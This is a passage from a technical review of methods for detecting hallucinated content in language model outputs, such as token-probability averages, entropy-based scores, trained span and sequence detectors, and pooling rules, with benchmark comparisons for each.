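Two cases from the paper show that LSC's ability to detect an error depends on the kind of error. In one, the model wrote that "France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War", but the source said that India opposed American involvement. LSC selected "opposed Indian" with a risk of 5.89, which put the response in the 99.9th percentile, while mean surprisal put it in the 39.5th. In the other, the model invented oven instructions for baking hard-boiled eggs. LSC selected the pair "Based on", and both scores ranked the response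 among roughly the safest 1%.

With a threshold that flags 10% of correct responses, LSC caught 9.4% of the errors in text the model wrote with high overall confidence and 14.7% of other errors. A random detector would catch 10% of each.

FELM contains 847 open-ended responses in which people checked each segment for factual errors. The probabilities came from three models that may not have written the text. LSC reached 59.55%, ahead of the mean at 57.27% and the minimum at 49.00%. Two scores that use every candidate token did better. Mean token entropy reached 63.15%, and energy, which takes the logarithm of the summed exponentiated logits at each position and averages it over positions, reached 64.87%. Manakul and colleagues also found an advantage for entropy when they used LLaMA to score biographies written by GPT-3.

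### Why the kind of average matters

The type of average used within a pair matters much more on RAGTruth than on question answering. On RAGTruth, LSC falls from 58.74% to 38.33% with a geometric mean and to 37.55% with a harmonic mean. All three versions score within half a point of each other on question answering.

Qiao and colleagues explain that the arithmetic mean keeps half of the neighbour's confidence when one word's probability approaches zero, while the geometric mean goes to zero as well. Two invented pairs make this concrete:

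| Pair | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Only the arithmetic mean ranks the pair of doubtful words as riskier. The geometric and harmonic means depend mostly on the least probable word, and their RAGTruth results are almost the same as those for that word alone (37.49%). Changing the average within each word had much less effect. With a geometric mean for the word and an arithmetic mean for the pair, the AUROC was 57.21% on RAGTruth and 60.41% on FELM, where it was slightly higher than LSC's.

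A programmer who averages log-probabilities over each pair is using the geometric mean, perhaps without intending to. Given this result, they would lose the smoothing that the method depends on.

The word boundaries contribute less than the averaging. When Qiao and colleagues split the same question-answering probabilities into groups of random size, the AUROC fell only from 79.86% to 78.83%. Shuffling the token order lowered it to 75.68%.

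Splitting at spaces also doesn't suit every language. In a further test, more than half of the 443 Japanese responses formed a single "word", so they had no pairs to compare. Using software to split the Japanese into words raised the AUROC by three to four points. Doing the same for Thai translations lowered the AUROC by more than 12 points, and plain perplexity was the best score for Thai with both models.

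### Letting a trained model find the spans

A two-word window is a crude approximation of a claim. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small add-on network of about 25 million parameters to find the spans and score them in one pass. The network takes the language model's internal states as input, so it isn't a grey-box method.

The training labels come from repeated sampling. For each of about 20,000 prompts, the language model generated one answer with greedy decoding and 20 more by random sampling. Another model split the greedy answer into claims and checked whether each sample supported or contradicted them. Each claim's label is the share of contradictions among the samples that address it.

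On five open models, the network matched these labels with an AUROC of 90.8% to 94.4%. Mean token entropy over the same kind of spans reached only 56.9% to 60.3%, even with the correct boundaries. A simpler classifier given the correct boundaries and the internal states reached 86.3% to 89.3%. Most of the gain over entropy therefore comes from the internal states and the training, not from the choice of spans.

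To score a whole answer, the network averages the answer's span scores, giving more weight to spans it has learned to treat as important. For Qwen3-14B, the whole-answer scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the answers' average labels.

Zhang and colleagues also had five people judge 2,000 spans for factual accuracy, and 18.6% were wrong. Discarding the 20% that the network rated most uncertain reduced the error rate among the rest to 10.5%, while discarding the 20% with the highest token entropy reduced it only to 15.2%.

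The labels measure agreement between samples, and 22.3% of the spans with a high uncertainty label were true. A low uncertainty label on a false span is harder to correct. If the model gives the same false birthplace in all 20 samples, the label for that claim is 0, and the network learns to rate it as safe.

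## Summaries learned from labelled examples

The mean, the minimum and the span scores all fix in advance how much each token counts. With enough answers marked right or wrong, software can fit those weights to the data instead. The simplest tool is logistic regression, which multiplies each of several summaries $x_i$ by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

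$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

If $x_1$ is the mean surprisal and $x_2$ the maximum, setting the weight $w_2$ to zero gives the same ranking as the mean alone. The weights are fitted so that the combined score best matches the labels, but they may suit only the model, task and labelling used in training.

### Four features and a small classifier

An early example comes from Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*. They had a second model read each text and reduced its probabilities to four numbers:

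- the minimum token probability;
- the average token probability;
- the largest gap at any position between the most probable token and the token in the text;
- the smallest spread at any position between the most and least probable tokens in the vocabulary.

In a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, the least probable one has a probability near zero, so the smallest spread nearly equals the lowest probability that the top candidate has at any position.

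The gap can distinguish two cases that have the same minimum. Suppose the year in the Duval sentence has a probability of 0.04. If the reading model spread its probability evenly over 25 years, the gap at the year is 0. If it assigned a probability of 0.9 to a different year, the gap is 0.86. A classifier can learn to treat the second case as worse.

Quevedo and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 10% of HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct texts with hallucinated ones for three of its tasks, and tested them on the rest. Guessing gets 50% on these tasks. They also tried each feature by itself:

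| Accuracy (task, reading model) | All four | Minimum | Average | Largest gap | Smallest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, GPT-J | 98% | 50% | 98% | 50% | 51% |
| Question answering, BART | 95% | 92% | 95% | 90% | 64% |
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 50% | 61% | 52% |

The average and the minimum mattered most on summaries and questions, and the gap mattered more on dialogue with the larger models. The most useful feature depends on the reading model as well as the task, so a user couldn't have picked it in advance.

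The 98% figure is probably misleading. When Quevedo and colleagues removed the source documents and gave the reading model only the summaries, accuracy with GPT-J was 99%. Nobody can tell whether a summary is faithful without its source, so the classifier had probably learned how HaluEval's false texts differ in style from its true ones. Quevedo and colleagues suspect such a pattern too, and suggest that unsupervised methods may suit the benchmark better.

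The other two tests are better evidence of transfer. HELM contains labelled sentences from six models, and the classifier trained on sentences from five of them before scoring those from the sixth. With Gemma 7B as the reading model, the AUC-PR was between 0.60 and 0.85, which is 0.09 to 0.16 above the PE-max baseline (presumably the highest token entropy). In the True-False dataset, the classifier trained on short statements about five topics and judged statements about a sixth. It did worse than the existing baseline and much worse than a classifier that uses internal states.

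### A weight for each candidate

Moslonka and colleagues start from the entropy production rate, which is the mean token entropy, estimated here from the 15 most likely candidates at each position. They then split each token's entropy into the contribution of each candidate, by rank:

$$s_{k,t} = -p_{(k),t}\log_2 p_{(k),t}$$

The weighted version, WEPR, has one set of weights for the average contribution of each rank and another for its maximum:

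$$\text{WEPR} = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_{k,t}\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k\max_t s_{k,t}$$

With 15 candidates, the formula has 31 weights. If every $\beta_k$ is 1 and the other weights are 0, it gives the plain entropy production rate.

Much of the signal can come from the lower-ranked candidates. At a confident position, a top candidate with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.14 bits, and a tenth candidate with a probability of 0.001 contributes 0.01 bits. At the guessed birth year, where all the candidates have a probability of 0.04, each contributes 0.19 bits. The top candidate's contribution hardly changes, but the tenth's is almost 19 times as large. The maximum terms keep that increase from being diluted in a long answer.

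Moslonka and colleagues fitted the weights separately for four open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, using only TriviaQA answers. Another model labelled the answers and agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of a sample of 1,333. They then applied the weights unchanged to WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, and to questions about a company's annual report. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the four models:

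| Test | Mean entropy | Quevedo's features | WEPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training task) | 77.4% | 81.9% | 84.3% |
| WebQuestions | 65.3% | 67.5% | 69.3% |
| Annual report | 82.0% | 84.6% | 86.9% |

WEPR's lead over mean entropy falls from 6.9 points on the training task to 4.0 and 4.9 on the others, so more than half of it carries over. But every method drops by 12 to 15 points on WebQuestions, where WEPR scores lower than mean entropy does on TriviaQA. The annual report test also differs from the others. The models answered 50 questions about one 81-page report, with and without the relevant pages. The detector had to recognise the answers written without them, which are more likely to be wrong but may be correct.

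The comparison leaves out the highest token entropy by itself, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the maximum terms and how much from weighting the ranks.

### Reading the probabilities in order

WEPR doesn't depend on the order of an answer's tokens, although the order can be informative. In the invented surname "Lemonnier", only the first token is surprising. The model is confident in the later tokens, which are just as false. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025), entropy was the best of the tested signals for recognising the first token of a hallucinated passage, but it worked less well on later tokens. None of the signals worked consistently at every position.

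*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) treats the token probabilities as a time series. For each token, it takes the log-probabilities of the written token and 19 alternatives. It adds five computed features, including the written token's rank, the entropy of the alternatives alone and the change in uncertainty since the previous token. A recurrent network with about 5 million parameters takes these 25 numbers per token and processes the sequence in both directions, so the score at one token can depend on the tokens before and after it.

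Shapiro and colleagues trained on about 60,000 labelled responses in chat, question answering, summarization and descriptions of structured data, and kept six other groups of tasks out of training. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and correct responses. On the whole test set, labelling every response the same way scores about 33, and random guessing about 51.

| Macro-F1 | Perplexity | HALT, Llama 3.1 8B | HALT, Qwen 2.5 7B |
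|---|---|---|---|
| Four training tasks, average | 31.8 | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| Algorithmic reasoning | 24.2 | 76.8 | 32.7 |
| Mathematics | 44.1 | 72.7 | 62.9 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 24.6 | 65.4 | 49.8 |
| Common sense | 33.3 | 56.7 | 41.3 |
| Code | 43.1 | 47.7 | 39.7 |
| World knowledge | 44.5 | 76.9 | 58.5 |

The two versions of HALT perform alike on the training tasks, but the Llama version transfers much better to the other six groups. Shapiro and colleagues tuned the design on Llama and only lightly adjusted it for Qwen, which may explain part of the difference. They also chose the settings and the threshold using validation data from all ten groups, so the six weren't entirely unseen. On code, averaging the entropy of the alternatives scored 66.7, beating both trained versions.

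The table makes perplexity look worse than it is, because every method had to use one threshold for all ten groups. Perplexity's scores on algorithmic reasoning, symbolic reasoning and world knowledge are the same as those of a detector that flags every response. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, shows a smaller gap between HALT and perplexity. On RAGTruth, HALT scored 70.7% and perplexity 63.0%. On FAVA, a set of knowledge-heavy questions, HALT scored 61.3% and perplexity 46.1%.

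A fairer test of reading in order compares HALT with other models trained on the same responses. A logistic regression on summary statistics of the whole response had a macro-F1 of 43.0, and HALT had 67.0. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that summaries discard useful information about when the uncertainty occurs. That seems likely, but HALT also receives far more numbers per response, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this extra input from the effect of order. Length explains little of the result, since the number of tokens alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 56%, compared with 72% for HALT.

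The responses Llama scored in the main test came from many sources, and Llama had not written most of them. On Llama's own answers, HALT's AUROC was 90% on SQuAD, 65% on CoQA and 59% on news summaries. That experiment didn't compare HALT with the mean or the minimum.

A HALT detector doesn't carry over to another language model. When the detector trained on Llama's probabilities was given Qwen's, its macro-F1 fell from 67.0 to 54.0. The detector trained on Qwen's probabilities fell from 62.7 to 51 when given Llama's, which is about the level of random guessing. Each language model therefore needs its own detector, which takes 10 to 25 minutes to train on a single graphics processor once the labelled responses exist.

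### Comparing an answer with the entropies of correct ones

Villani and colleagues use labels more sparingly. Their Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) has no weights to fit. The labels only select which answers go into a reference collection:

1. The software collects the token entropies from all the answers marked correct.
2. For any entropy $z$, the reference function $\hat{F}_0(z)$ gives the share of those tokens with an entropy of at most $z$.
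3. For a new answer, the software looks up the mean entropy $\bar{h}$ and the highest entropy $h_{\max}$ in this function and takes the geometric mean:

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat{F}_0(\bar{h})\cdot\hat{F}_0(h_{\max})}$$

If 80% of the reference tokens have entropy below an answer's mean and 98% have entropy below its maximum, the score is $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.98} = 0.885$.

The second factor can't exceed 1, so the highest entropy matters less as answers get longer. If tokens are independent, the highest entropy in a correct ten-token answer exceeds about 91% of the reference tokens on average, so an extreme value can raise the score by about 5%. In a correct 200-token answer, it exceeds 99.5% of them, so an extreme value can raise the score by only 0.25%. A single guessed year in a long answer would hardly change the score, even though the formula includes the maximum.

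Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers for each combination. For the two models with full results in their main table, the gain over mean entropy was small:

| AUROC, average of eight datasets | Mean entropy | CES |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.4% | 67.8% |

CES was ahead in ten of the 16 comparisons, but most of the differences were smaller than the error margins of about three points. Its average rank over all 80 combinations was close to that of the best methods that sample several answers. Mean entropy scored almost the same as CES for these two models, so much of that success may come from the mean.

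The labels were unnecessary. A version that builds the reference from all the answers, right and wrong, beat the labelled version in 78.8% of the comparisons, usually by a tiny margin. Villani and colleagues built the reference and measured the AUROC on the same 500 answers, so the results don't show whether the method transfers to unseen tasks. The overlap probably inflates the numbers only slightly, because the reference function rescales the entropies without changing their order.

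They also found that the entropy distributions of wrong and right answers still differed significantly in all 80 combinations after they removed the difference in means. With thousands of pooled tokens, however, even a very small difference is statistically significant, and CES gains little from the remaining difference.

### Pooling trained token scores

Other detectors learn a risk score for each token from internal states or the text itself, rather than from output probabilities. Judging a whole answer still requires a rule for combining the token scores. However, a detector can learn to give a harmless "But" a low risk score even if the word was improbable, so the rule may not have to correct for such words.

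TokenHD, the detector in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, reads only the question and the answer. For its training labels, four language models marked the wrong passages in maths solutions written by GPT-4o mini, and the developers combined the marks into a score for every token. Few tokens were marked, so in an ordinary average of the training errors, the unmarked tokens would dilute the marked ones. The developers gave the marked tokens more weight to prevent this. If 5% of the tokens in a solution are marked, each marked token counts 19 times as much as an unmarked one, so the two groups have equal influence.

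The largest TokenHD model had a token-level F1 of 64.6% on wrong solutions to maths problems, but only 49.4% and 41.3% on two sets of programming problems, which it had not seen in training. Adding programming examples to the training data raised the programming results to 73.6% and 70.2% and left the maths result unchanged. The developers also rank whole answers by their token scores to choose the best of several.

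Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, compare such rules directly. Their network turns the language model's internal state at each token into 256 learned features $u_t$. Mean pooling averages each feature over the answer, and a final layer with weights $w$ converts the result into one score. As that layer is linear, this is the same as scoring every token and averaging the scores:

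$$w^\top\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t\right) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w^\top u_t$$

Max pooling instead keeps the highest value of each feature. Different features can peak at different tokens, so the result combines evidence from several tokens, whereas the maximum surprisal depends on only one. Fujikawa and Sato also tested HaMI, an earlier detector that scores each token and averages the worst tenth of the scores.

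On short answers of 6 to 35 tokens, max pooling beat mean pooling in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by about two points on average. The full mean beat HaMI's worst tenth in 11 of the 12. For longer texts, they used LongFact prompts with two limits on length:

| AUROC on LongFact | Limit in tokens | Full mean | Worst tenth (HaMI) | Max of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 76.8% | 68.3% | 78.1% |
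| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 85.1% | 81.8% | 86.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 256 | 66.9% | 67.2% | 75.0% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1,024 | 72.8% | 71.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 256 | 75.3% | 73.0% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,024 | 74.2% | 78.3% | 78.8% |

Max pooling scored highest in every row, by a wide margin with Mistral Nemo and by about a point with the smaller Llama. The worst tenth clearly beat the full mean only once, on the longest answers from the largest model. HaMI's network and training settings differ from those of the mean-pooling detector, so the gap between their columns isn't due to the pooling rule alone.

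The long-answer results are less certain than the short-answer results. GPT-5 mini labelled the LongFact answers from its own knowledge, without reference texts. At the 1,024-token limit, the training sets for Mistral Nemo and the largest Llama contained only 69 and 35 hallucinated answers. The prompts also changed with the limit, so the table doesn't show how length by itself affects each rule.

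The advantage of the maximum depends on learning the features before pooling. When Fujikawa and Sato pooled the raw internal states and applied the network afterwards, max pooling did worse than mean pooling in nine of the 12 short-answer combinations. A large value in a raw internal state may be unrelated to errors, whereas a feature can be trained to take high values when there is an error.

HALT uses a compromise between mean and maximum pooling at the same stage. Its recurrent network produces a state for each token, and HALT averages the 15% of states with the largest magnitude. Averaging all the states instead lowered the validation macro-F1 by 1.8 points, and taking the maximum lowered it by 2.4. Shares from 5% to 50% gave scores within 0.8 points of the original. The states already contain information from neighbouring tokens, which may be why the choice of pooling matters less in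 HALT than it did for Mistral Nemo's long answers.
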